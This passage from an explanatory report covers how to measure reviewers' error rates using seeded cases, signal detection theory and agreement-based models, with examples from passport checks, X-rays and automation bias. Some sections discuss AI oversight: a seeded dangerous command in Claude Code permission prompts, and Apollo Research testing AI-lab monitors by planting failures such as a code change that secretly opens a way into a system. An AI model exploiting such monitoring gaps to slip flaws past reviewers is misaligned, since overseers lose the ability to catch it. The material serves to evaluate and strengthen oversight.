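Here *H* is the share of wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns, and *F* is the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns. The function z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, and Excel calculates it with NORM.S.INV.

| | z(*H*) | z(*F*) | Sensitivity *d′* | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A** | 0.842 | −1.282 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
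| **Reviewer B** | 0.253 | −1.881 | 2.13 | 0.81 |

The two reviewers distinguish right decisions from wrong ones about equally well, but B needs more evidence before he overturns a decision. The office should tell him how much doubt is enough to overturn one, rather than train him to spot wrong decisions better.

Suppose that Reviewer C also catches 60% of the errors but overturns 20% of the right decisions. Her sensitivity is only 1.1, so she may well need the course even though she catches as many errors as B.

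The share of correct answers mixes sensitivity with the threshold, so it would not have shown this. In a test where half of the decisions are wrong, A is right on 85% of files and B on 78.5%. Among 1,000 real decisions, 30 of them wrong, A catches 24 errors and overturns 97 right decisions, while B catches 18 and overturns 29. A is therefore right on 897 decisions and B on 959, which reverses the ranking.

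Which threshold is better depends on the prevalence, the reviewer's sensitivity, and the costs and benefits of each outcome, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains. Let *p* be the prevalence and *k* the number of false alarms that do as much harm as one miss. If correct outcomes cost nothing, the best threshold is

*c* = ln[(1 − *p*) / (*p* × *k*)] / *d′*

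With a prevalence of 3%, A's threshold is best if a miss does about 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, and B's is best if it does about 6 times as much. The office cannot learn from the seeded cases how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. It has to decide that as a matter of policy before it asks B to behave more like A.

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI systems. It argues that effective oversight depends on reliably detecting errors, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect both sensitivity and the threshold. Low sensitivity is therefore not necessarily the reviewer's fault. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists ways a workplace can make errors hard to detect, such as scattering the relevant information across several systems or allowing too little time to see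 it. In two online experiments for *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence*, people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Both what they learned beforehand and how the screen presented the information affected how well they detected errors. The office should check whether Reviewer C has to open three windows to compare a payslip with the system's figure before it sends her on a course.

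Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors too, but point out that this requires choosing a standard of fairness. Suppose the system requires more documents from applicants in one district. Whether this is an error may depend on whether fairness means the same requirements for everyone or the same requirements for people with the same risk of fraud. The office has to choose a standard before it can build a seeded case, since otherwise the case has no known answer. It may also have to show the reviewer two or more files, because an application from that district can look normal by itself.

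Estimating sensitivity takes a fair number of cases. Suppose A and B each reviewed 100 seeded errors and 100 correct decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between their thresholds is roughly 0.2 to 0.9, so B is almost certainly more cautious. But their sensitivities could still differ by up to about 0.7 in either direction. At one seeded error a day, collecting this data would take 100 working days. *Aviation Security*, an audit of US airport screening, also warns against using covert test results as the only measure of an individual screener's performance.

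A reviewer who sees few cases may also catch every error, and the formula has no value for z(1). If she caught all 25 of 25 errors, Wixted would replace 100% with 1 − 0.5/25, or 98%. If she raised no false alarms on 25 right decisions, the corresponding correction replaces 0% with 0.5/25, or 2%. When many reviewers have perfect scores, though, the office should add harder cases instead of relying on the correction.

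Reviewers' impressions do not always fit two curves of equal spread. The office can rely less on that assumption by asking reviewers how sure they are of each decision. It then calculates *H* and *F* several times, first counting only the overturns that reviewers were certain of, then adding the less certain ones, and plots *H* against *F*. The area under the resulting curve measures sensitivity without assuming that the impressions follow a particular distribution.

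### Passport officers checking faces

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues used cases with known answers to test staff at the Australian Passport Office. When someone applies for a passport, software searches existing passport photos for similar faces. If a photo shows the applicant under another name, the application may be fraudulent. The software can only rank the photos by similarity, so a person has to decide whether any of them shows the applicant.

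The researchers recreated this task with real passport photos. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million images and returned the eight most similar faces of other people. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with a photo of the applicant, often taken many years earlier. Participants had to pick out the applicant or answer that the applicant was not there. Each judged 180 lists, with up to 18 seconds per list.

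| Group | People | Correct answers | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Students and members of the public** | 48 | 47.6% | −0.09 |
| **Passport officers** | 24 | 48.1% | −0.03 |
| **Specialist facial examiners** | 7 | 69.1% | 0.06 |

The passport officers had worked at the passport office for eight years on average and used such lists every day, yet they did no better than untrained people. Length of employment did not predict accuracy. Time pressure probably explains little of their poor accuracy, because students in an earlier experiment had no time limit and were still right on only 39% to 45% of lists, depending on the age of the applicants.

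The officers' 48% accuracy was far better than picking at random from nine possible answers. But someone who answered "not there" every time would have been right on 50% of the lists without ever finding a match. White and colleagues therefore also counted each kind of error separately.

The examiners' advantage was about 20 points. Their threshold did not differ significantly from the other groups', so they seem to have been better at telling faces apart. When the applicant was in the list, the examiners picked the wrong face less often than the other groups but answered "not there" just as often. They also raised fewer false alarms when there was no match. White and colleagues suggest that the examiners' expertise may lie in noticing differences between faces, which would help them more in ruling out lookalikes than in recognising matches.

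It is not clear why the examiners, of whom there were only seven, did better. They had more training and spent more of their day comparing faces, but they may also have stayed in the job because they had a talent for it. Individual passport staff scored from 20% to 85%, and White and colleagues recommend using tests to choose people for this work. A benefits office could test its reviewers with seeded cases before it gives the most senior ones the hardest files.

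The 52% error rate does not apply to the daily work of a passport office. Half of the lists in the experiment contained a match, whereas White and colleagues cite one estimate that about 1 in 400 applications is fraudulent. They suggest inserting known matches into the lists that officers check at work, which would be seeding.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which errors were much rarer. Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that writes and runs software for its user. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running commands, so the user reviews one small decision after another.

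Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

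Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The 95% confidence interval is about 11.5% to 15.7%, so chance cannot explain the low rate. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic has an interest in this result. It published the study on 7 August 2026 to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts in its own product with an automated check called auto mode. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, including nearly all of those that the testers refused. The worse people do in the study, the stronger the case for replacing the prompts. This does not make the figures wrong, but it would be good for another organisation to repeat the experiment.

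The test setting could have affected the result in either direction. People may be more careful when they know they are being evaluated. But they may also be less careful, because a dangerous command in a test environment doesn't threaten anything of their own, and someone paid to finish a coding task may reasonably assume that the prompts are a routine part of the setup.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command. This kept the errors rare, as they are in real use, and gave the testers little chance to learn what the study was about. But each person's catch rate could only be 0% or 100%, so the study measures the catch rate of the group, not of any individual. The decline over a session therefore comes from comparing different people. Testers who approve everything quickly might also get through more prompts, and some of the decline would then reflect who reached the fiftieth prompt rather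 than fatigue or habit. Anthropic does not report how it chose when the dangerous command appeared.

Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so nobody can tell whether they failed to see the danger or saw something odd and let it pass. In ordinary use, people refuse 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. If the testers had refused 3% of the harmless ones, their sensitivity as a group would be about 0.8 and their threshold about 1.5, meaning they were poor at distinguishing dangerous commands and also very reluctant to refuse. If they had refused 13.6% of the harmless prompts, their sensitivity would be zero. The study could have counted refusals of ordinary harmless prompts, without seeding any.

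### Whether seeded cases predict real performance

People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which researchers call the prevalence effect. In baggage screening, Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute it to a shift in how screeners tend to respond, which is a rise in the threshold in the terms used above. White and colleagues cite laboratory work on checking photo identification, in which people were worse at detecting mismatches when only 10% of cases contained one.

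This can make a test badly misleading. Suppose a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2.1 takes a test in which half of the decisions are wrong. He uses a threshold of 0 and catches 85% of the errors. In his regular work, where errors are rare, his threshold rises to 0.81 and he catches about 60%. Based on the test, the office would think he misses 15% of errors, but he misses about 40% in his regular work, even though his eyesight and knowledge have not changed.

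Some increase in the threshold is reasonable, since the formula for the best threshold gives a higher value when errors are rarer. But a reviewer who has upheld 200 decisions in a row has probably not worked out how many false alarms would be as bad as one miss, so his threshold may rise much too far.

A low rate of seeding keeps the test closer to ordinary work, but airports also use projected weapons to make threats less rare, so that screeners keep looking for them. If seeding makes the benefits office's reviewers more alert, their catch rate may fall once seeding ends, and the measured rate is accurate only while it continues.

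Reviewers may also behave differently when they suspect a test, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that tests with planted flaws plausibly overstate how well reviewers detect real ones for this reason. At the end of a round, an office can check how well it disguised its seeded cases by showing some reviewers a mix of seeded and real files they have already decided and asking which ones they think were planted. If they cannot tell, their suspicions are unlikely to have distorted the results much. The office should use new material in the next round, since these reviewers now know what the old cases look like.

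Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images of bags and trays with projected weapons. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic, either because the weapon lay in an implausible position, such as seeming to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because no terrorist would hide it there. The proportion was 65% for weapons projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected into a bag or suitcase. An awkward-looking weapon should be easier to find, so the 88% detection rate is probably higher than the rate for real weapons.

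The projected weapons were still useful for comparing screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that screeners who detect more of them also do better in a separate certification test. A benefits office can likewise trust seeded cases more for comparing two reviewers, or the same reviewers before and after a change, than for estimating how many real errors reviewers miss. It could also ask experienced staff who are not taking the test to rate how realistic the cases are, and discard the ones that look artificial.

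Even with more realistic files, the test team can only plant errors that it has thought of. If it works from past appeals, it will reproduce the kinds of error that somebody noticed and complained about. A reviewer could catch all of these and still miss a type of error that nobody in the office has recognised. The testing procedure may also have faults. GAO later reported that the TSA had found deficiencies in its own covert testing in 2015.

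### Testing a whole chain of checks

Many decisions pass through an automated check before a person sees them. At the companies developing the most advanced AI systems, AI agents now do much of the programming and research. Automated monitors examine what the agents do and flag suspicious activity, and people review a very small share of it.

Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research report that Apollo has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors by planting failures in records of real agent activity. They found no comparable published test of the people who review what the monitors flag. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment approved commands in a coding session rather than investigating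 flagged activity, so the experiment did not test this kind of review.

Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring an end-to-end miss rate. A company would plant flaws, such as a code change that secretly opens a way into a system, across all of its AI agents' activity, including activity that the monitors never examine. It would then measure the share of flaws that neither the monitors nor the human reviewers identify. For decisions that a company reserves for people, such as whether to release a model, they suggest planting flawed proposals from AI agents and counting how many the responsible people override.

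The end-to-end miss rate can be much higher than an ordinary miss rate. Suppose the benefits office plants 100 wrong decisions among all its applications, and its reviewers see only flagged files. The software flags 40 of the 100, and the reviewers overturn 30 of those. The reviewers missed 25% of the errors they saw, but the end-to-end miss rate is 70%. Better training could not reduce it below 60%, because 60 of the errors never reached a reviewer.

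An office that publishes only the 70% could blame the wrong part of the process, so it should also report the flagging software's misses and the reviewers' misses separately. It also needs to plant correct decisions, because if the software flagged everything and the reviewers overturned everything, the end-to-end miss rate would be zero. If a company's reviewers see only a tiny share of the activity, hardly any of the planted flaws may reach them. The company would then have to plant more cases directly among the flagged ones to learn anything about its reviewers.

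## Estimating reviewer error when no answer is known

Seeded cases take work to build, and for most real files nobody knows the right answer. An office can still estimate how often its reviewers are wrong if at least three of them decide the same files independently. Reviewers who make few errors agree more often than reviewers who make many, so how often reviewers agree is some evidence of how accurate they are.

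### Working back from agreement to accuracy

Suppose three reviewers each decide whether to grant or refuse the same applications, without seeing one another's decisions or the system's. The simplest way to estimate their error rates assumes that every application has one right answer, that each reviewer is as accurate on applications that should be granted as on those that should be refused, and that the reviewers make their errors independently.

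Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are *a*₁ and *a*₂, then

agreement = *a*₁ × *a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂)

which rearranges to

2 × agreement − 1 = (2*a*₁ − 1) × (2*a*₂ − 1)

A reviewer's margin, 2*a* − 1, is the share of files she gets right minus the share she gets wrong. It is 1 for someone who is always right and 0 for someone who decides by tossing a coin.

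| Pair | Agreement | Product of the two margins |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewers 1 and 2** | 82% | 0.64 |
| **Reviewers 1 and 3** | 74% | 0.48 |
| **Reviewers 2 and 3** | 74% | 0.48 |

Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives the square of Reviewer 1's margin, 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.64. Her margin is therefore 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. Reviewer 2's margin is 0.64 / 0.8 = 0.8, so his accuracy is also 90%. Reviewer 3's margin is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, so her accuracy is 80%.

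Accuracies of 10%, 10% and 20% would produce the same agreement, because the product of two negative margins is also positive. The office therefore has to assume that its reviewers are right more often than wrong, an assumption that is usually safe.

Two reviewers are not enough to estimate how accurate each one is. Agreement of 82% fits two people who are each right on 90% of files, but it also fits one who is always right and one who is right on 82%. The office would need a further assumption, for example that both are equally accurate or that it already knows the accuracy of one. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used only two annotators, both language models, and constrained its estimates with 400 human-labelled examples and a prior assumption that the models were mostly right.

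### Separate rates for misses and false alarms

Assuming that reviewers are equally accurate on both answers is a mistake when one answer is rare. *Assessing rater performance without a 'gold standard' using consensus theory*, which makes this assumption, reports that its estimates appeared robust in 1,200 simulated data sets even when raters leaned towards one answer. But a reviewer with high overall accuracy can still have a high miss rate.

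*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives an example using chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers independently looked for thickening of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. Each pair of readers agreed on 93% to 96% of the X-rays, and the simple formula would give accuracies of 95% to 98%. Most of the men were healthy, however, and the readers' estimated accuracy was much lower for the few who were not.

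| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms among healthy men** | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| **Misses among affected men** | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| **Misses if the majority counts as correct** | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |

Treating the majority reading as correct makes the readers look more accurate because, when two of them miss disease in the same man, he is counted as healthy and neither miss is recorded.

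Three readers can produce eight patterns of answers, from three positives to three negatives. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns (three miss rates, three false-alarm rates and the prevalence), so the data are just sufficient. Two readers would provide only three independent numbers for five unknowns. Walter and Irwig describe a solution in which the two readers examine two groups with different prevalence and are assumed to have the same error rates in both. That gives six numbers for six unknowns. A benefits office could try this with simple and complicated applications, but reviewers probably make more errors on the complicated ones.

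The rates can be calculated and still be imprecise. The model estimates that about 5% of the men have thickening, so the miss rates depend on roughly 90 men. Reader 2's miss rate has a standard error of 17 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 69%. An office whose system is wrong in 3% of decisions would have the same difficulty estimating how often its reviewers miss errors.

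### The Dawid and Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed the general version of this model, which allows more than two answers. It describes each reviewer with a table called a confusion matrix. For every possible right answer, the table contains the probability that the reviewer will give each answer. As *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) explains, the key assumption is that the reviewers' responses are independent once the right answer is fixed.

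If the office knew the right answers, it could count each reviewer's errors. If it knew the error rates, it could work out the probable answers. It knows neither, so a computer alternates between the two:

1. It gives every file a provisional probability for each answer, for instance based on the majority.
2. It treats those probabilities as if they were fractions of files, and calculates each reviewer's error rates and the share of files with each answer.
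3. It uses these rates to recalculate the probabilities for every file. For each possible answer, it multiplies that answer's overall share by the probability that each reviewer would have responded as they did, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the figures hardly change.

A reviewer who often raises false alarms therefore has less influence on the final answer. By Walter and Irwig's estimates, a man has about a 27% probability of having thickening if only Reader 1 sees it, and about 6% if only Reader 2 does. A majority vote would classify both men as healthy despite this difference.

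The repeated steps are known as the EM algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure". *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* cautions that the quality of the algorithm's solution is hard to characterise in general, because it can settle on an answer that is not the best available. It is therefore wise to run the algorithm from several starting points. More categories also require more data. In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, which meant estimating 12 error rates for each anaesthetist.

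According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the model does better than majority voting when annotators have different patterns of error. The paper also describes an extension called GLAD, which estimates how difficult each item is as well. GLAD gives the probability that a reviewer is right as 1 / (1 + e^(−*αβ*)), where *α* is the reviewer's ability and *β* is higher for easier items. A reviewer with an ability of 2 would be right about 95% of the time on a file with a *β* of 1.5, but only about 60% of the time on one with a *β* of 0.2. GLAD can therefore account for reviewers making errors on the same hard files, but if they all confidently give the same wrong answer, it will estimate that the file is easy.

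All these models also assume that a right answer exists. When the rule does not settle the answer, a reviewer who follows a defensible minority reading will appear inaccurate.

### Shared errors look like accuracy

Suppose the three reviewers from the first example share the misunderstanding about child maintenance, and it makes them all wrong on 100 of 1,000 applications. On the other 900, their accuracies are still 90%, 90% and 80%, so their overall accuracies fall to 81%, 81% and 72%. But agreement rises from 82% to 83.8% for Reviewers 1 and 2, and from 74% to 76.6% for the other pairs. The formula now gives accuracies of 91%, 91% and 82%, which are slightly higher than before and about 10 points too high.

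If only some reviewers share errors, the calculation can also attribute errors to the wrong reviewer. Suppose Reviewers 1 and 2 are each right on 80% of files and make exactly the same mistakes, while Reviewer 3, who trained elsewhere, is right on 90% and makes mistakes independently of them. Reviewers 1 and 2 agree on everything, and each agrees with Reviewer 3 on 74% of files. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for Reviewers 1 and 2 and 74% for Reviewer 3, so the best reviewer looks like the worst. Walter and Irwig warn about this problem and point out that Reader 2's poor results in the X-ray study are also consistent with errors shared by the other two readers.

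Collecting more files does not solve the problem and only makes a wrong estimate look more certain. In simulations of medical tests, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) found in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that the bias from wrongly assuming independence hardly changed when they increased the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 people.

Three reviewers also cannot show that the assumption of independent errors is false, because the model uses all seven numbers and leaves none for a test. A fourth reviewer would raise the count to 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so the office could compare the observed patterns with those the model predicts. Walter and Irwig caution that this test may fail to detect dependence, and Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues, in *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, also found problems with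 such tests. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that errors are independent.

### Reducing the dependence on one assumption

The office can choose reviewers who are less likely to make the same mistakes, such as people from different teams who learned the rules from different trainers. In *Latent Class Analysis*, Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) consider independence between medical tests more plausible when the tests work on different scientific principles. Varied training does not prevent errors caused by problems in the file, such as a missing page.

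Known answers for some of the files help more. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the statisticians Albert and Dodd found it nearly impossible to tell from the data which model of dependence was right. But when even a small percentage of cases had definitive answers, the choice of model made little difference to the estimated error rates. Koukounari and colleagues consider such answers necessary when prevalence is low, as it usually is among automated decisions. The benefits office could draw a random sample of files and establish the facts from employers, banks and landlords. Seeded cases could supplement the sample.

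When no answers are known, the office should report a range of accuracies. The table shows the accuracies implied by the original agreement rates of 82%, 74% and 74% if all three reviewers are wrong together on some share of the files and make independent errors on the rest.

| Files on which all three share an error | Reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 | Reviewer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 90% | 90% | 80% |
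| **5%** | 85% | 85% | 75% |
| **10%** | 80% | 80% | 70% |

Every row fits the agreement rates exactly, so the office has to use its knowledge of the work to judge which rows are plausible. Reviewer 3 is 10 points behind her colleagues in every row, but a different kind of shared error, such as errors that only Reviewers 1 and 2 share, could remove that gap.

Real data can produce ranges just as wide. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, analysed five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection, in 320 patients in Thailand. One blood test's estimated false-alarm rate among uninfected patients was 13% in a model with independent errors, and 24% or 25% in two models where several tests could be wrong together on uninfected patients. The estimate was 16% in a model with shared errors only among infected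 patients, which predicted the data almost as well as the best model.

These uncertainties do not justify going back to treating a single reviewer's answers as correct. In Keddie and colleagues' simulations, treating one imperfect test as perfect was much worse than wrongly assuming independence. An office makes the first of these mistakes when it scores its junior reviewers against a senior one.

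### Panels, later outcomes and appeals

Medical researchers also lack answers known to be correct. *Use of expert panels to define the reference standard in diagnostic research* (2013) notes that most conditions have no single error-free test, and that errors in the final classification can seriously bias a study's results. One response is to have several experts decide the diagnosis using all the available information.

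A panel's majority vote corrects many of its members' independent errors, but not the errors they all share. Suppose three experts review 1,000 files. On 950 of them, each expert is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent. On the other 50, a shared misunderstanding makes all three wrong. One expert alone would get about 95 of the 950 wrong and the majority only about 27, but the panel would still get all of the other 50 wrong. An office therefore gains more from adding a member with different training, or giving the panel evidence that the reviewers never had, than from adding another member with the same training.

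Later outcomes do not depend on anyone's opinion of the file, but an organisation often sees them for only one of its possible decisions. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but never whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose it accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of those 700 default. The lender knows that 5% of its acceptances turned out badly, but anywhere from 0 to 300 of the refused applicants would have repaid. A reviewer who accepts only the safest applicants will have an excellent repayment record even if she turns away many good borrowers.

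Medical researchers call a similar problem partial verification, where only some patients receive the definitive test. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes a correction that works if patients with the same result on the test under study were chosen for verification at random. Suppose the benefits office investigates all the decisions its reviewers overturned and a random 10% of those they upheld. It can then count each upheld decision in the sample as ten. If investigators instead choose the upheld files that look suspicious, the correction fails unless the office knows exactly how they chose.

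Weighting cannot help the lender, because it has no outcomes for refused applicants. To get some, it could accept a small random share of the people it would normally refuse, at some cost. A benefits office can often investigate a random sample of refusals instead, since entitlement depends mostly on facts that already exist. Even a complete outcome may be a poor guide to whether the decision was sound, because a borrower may lose his job a year after a sound decision to lend to him.

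Appeals give the office an outside ruling on some of its refusals, but applicants choose whether to appeal. Suppose the office refuses 2,000 people, 200 appeal and 120 win, an overturn rate of 60%. If the tribunal is always right, at least 120 refusals, or 6%, were wrong. The true share depends on the 1,800 people who did not appeal. If 5% of their refusals were wrong, the overall error rate is 10.5%, and if 30% were wrong, it is 33%. Some people don't appeal because they accept the refusal, others because they are ill, cannot understand the letter or have given up.

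The overturn rate can also change even if the reviewers' work stays the same. If the office simplified its appeal form, 400 people might appeal against the same 2,000 refusals and 160 might win. The overturn rate would fall from 60% to 40%, even though the appeals had uncovered 40 more wrong refusals. An applicant may also win because she brings a document that the reviewer never saw, so the refusal may have been wrong even though the reviewer did not misjudge the file. The office should therefore read the tribunal's reasons before counting an overturned refusal as a reviewer's error.

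### Re-examining only the disagreements

When an office compares its reviewers with the automated system, it may ask someone to recheck only the cases where they differ. This finds errors efficiently but gives a biased measure of how many the system makes. Each disagreement is first counted as an apparent system error, then removed from the count if the person rechecking it sides with the system. Nobody rechecks the cases where both agreed, so the system's error count can only fall or stay the same.

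Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, checked an automated evaluator against human labels. Five experts divided 600 responses from AI models among themselves and marked whether each gave usable help with a harmful request. The evaluator judged the same responses and disagreed with the human label on 84. Only the expert had marked the response as harmful in 74 of these, and only the evaluator had in the other 10.

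Reviewers then labelled the 84 responses again. They saw only the request and the response, not the earlier verdicts. They reversed 18 of the human labels, 16 in the larger group and 2 in the smaller. The evaluator's measured miss rate fell from 28.5% (74 of 260 harmful responses) to 23.6% (58 of 246).

The blind second look was well designed, and it shows that more than a fifth of the evaluator's apparent errors may have been errors in the human labels. But it left the other 516 labels unchanged, including those for 330 responses that both the expert and the evaluator had marked as not harmful. If 17 of those 330 were harmful, the evaluator missed 75 of 263 harmful responses, and its miss rate returns to 28.5%. Timm and colleagues had a second person label 20% of the original sample, and agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.80, but they used those labels only to measure agreement, not to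 correct the reference answers.

An office can avoid most of this bias by re-examining a random sample of agreements along with the disagreements, mixed together so that whoever re-examines them cannot tell which is which. Suppose a reviewer and the system agree on 900 files and disagree on 100. The office reopens all 100 disagreements and a random 100 of the agreements, and finds that the reviewer and the system were both wrong on 4 of those agreements. That suggests about 36 shared errors among the 900, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 14 to 89. A review of the disagreements alone would have missed all of these errors.

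## How the system's output changes reviewers' errors and their agreement

A reviewer and the system may make the same error because both relied on the same misleading document, or because the reviewer saw the system's wrong answer and accepted it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes two kinds of error that result. In an omission error, someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, someone follows the system's wrong advice although other evidence contradicts it.

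To measure how a system's output changes reviewers' errors, researchers have to compare reviewers who see the output with reviewers who don't. A low catch rate alone, such as the 13.6% in Anthropic's permission-prompt study, does not show automation bias, because the same people might have missed the errors without seeing the output.

### Anchoring, attention and effort

An anchor is a starting value that pulls later judgments towards it. If the system estimates that an applicant needs 26 hours of care a week, a reviewer who would have written 20 may write 23. Yes-or-no answers can act as anchors too.

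Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The 12 scored pairs were difficult, and half showed two different people. One group saw only the photographs. Two other groups also saw a label, "same person" or "different people". The label was attributed to a computer for one of these groups and to a human for the other. The researchers had invented the labels, and each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest.

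| Label shown | Matching pairs judged "same" | Non-matching pairs judged "same" | Sensitivity *d′* | Threshold *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| **"Same person"** | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| **"Different people"** | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

Howard and colleagues found that the labels moved the threshold, so volunteers needed less evidence to give the answer they had already read. They found no clear change in sensitivity, which should have fallen if labels distract people from the faces, as earlier researchers had suggested. Telling reviewers to look harder may therefore do little about anchoring.

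The computer's labels and the human's had almost the same effect, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people than said they distrusted computers. The effect of the human's labels is also a reason to hide a first reviewer's decision from the second.

The output can also affect where a reviewer looks. If the system highlights a conflict in an applicant's declared income, the reviewer may check the payslips and close the file without reading the tenancy agreement. Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, found a pattern consistent with this when people reviewed AI-generated video advertisements with an AI's findings on screen. In scenes that several reviewers saw, only one reviewer marked the problem in 30 of the 260 cases where the AI had flagged the product, compared with 26 of the 29 cases where it had not. But the unflagged problems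 may have been harder to see, so the comparison does not prove that the flags drew attention away from them.

Disagreeing with the system often takes more work than agreeing. A benefits reviewer might uphold a refusal with one click but have to write a page of reasons to overturn it, and perhaps defend them to a manager. In the advertisement study, rejecting a finding took one click and the explanation was optional. Reviewers rejected 153 of the AI's 187 findings about mispronounced words, so they were willing to overrule it, at least when they could hear the narration for themselves and rejection was easy.

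### What happens when the system is wrong

A system that is usually right can improve reviewers' overall accuracy while making them worse at catching its errors. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), 160 people compared 40 pairs of faces on their own and another 40 with the answers of a simulated face-recognition system. Participants knew the system was right 95% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 82.2% to 91.3%, but they would have reached 95% by accepting every answer.

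The system was wrong on two of the 40 assisted pairs. The 130 participants who said they trusted it judged an average of 1.06 of these two correctly, compared with 1.55 on equivalent pairs without the system's answer. For the 30 who did not trust it, the average fell less, from 1.57 to 1.33. The trusting group still gained more accuracy overall, because the system was right on the other 38 pairs.

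These averages imply that the average participant corrected about 1.1 of the system's errors and overturned about 2.6 of its right answers. Fifteen people got every assisted pair right, so it was possible to correct the system's errors without overturning its right answers. Of the 37 people who scored exactly 95%, eight accepted all of the system's answers, and another eight corrected both of its errors but overturned two right answers. An office that looked only at accuracy could not tell these two groups apart.

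Experienced reviewers can also be misled by a system's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which made the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
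|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are very large, but right suggestions probably contributed to them by raising the figures in the first column. The table does not include unaided ratings of the same images, so this effect cannot be separated from the harm done by wrong suggestions. The test was also unusually severe, because the system was perfect at first and then wrong on 30% of cases. Even so, the most experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

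It is unclear whether time pressure makes this worse. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds each. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. Overall, accuracy rose from 65.3% for first answers to 78.9% for final answers, and it rose more with 2 seconds than with 10.

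On the pairs that the system got wrong, participants' accuracy fell between their first and final answers. The relative fall was 44% with a 2-second limit, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds. The differences between the time limits were not statistically significant, but there were only two system errors per limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Participants switched to the system's wrong answer in 33% of cases where they had called their first answer a guess, and in 7% where they had called it definite. A benefits reviewer who doubts her own reading of a file may be similarly likely to accept the system's wrong answer.

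### Assistance that reviewers could check

Reviewers did better with an assistant that showed its evidence. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, built one for debt-collection cases in which the defendant has not responded. A court can then grant the creditor a default judgment, but must first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. The assistant uses a language model to recommend whether a file meets each requirement and quotes the passages it relied on. Software confirms that each quotation appears in the file, and the reviewer can open the original page.

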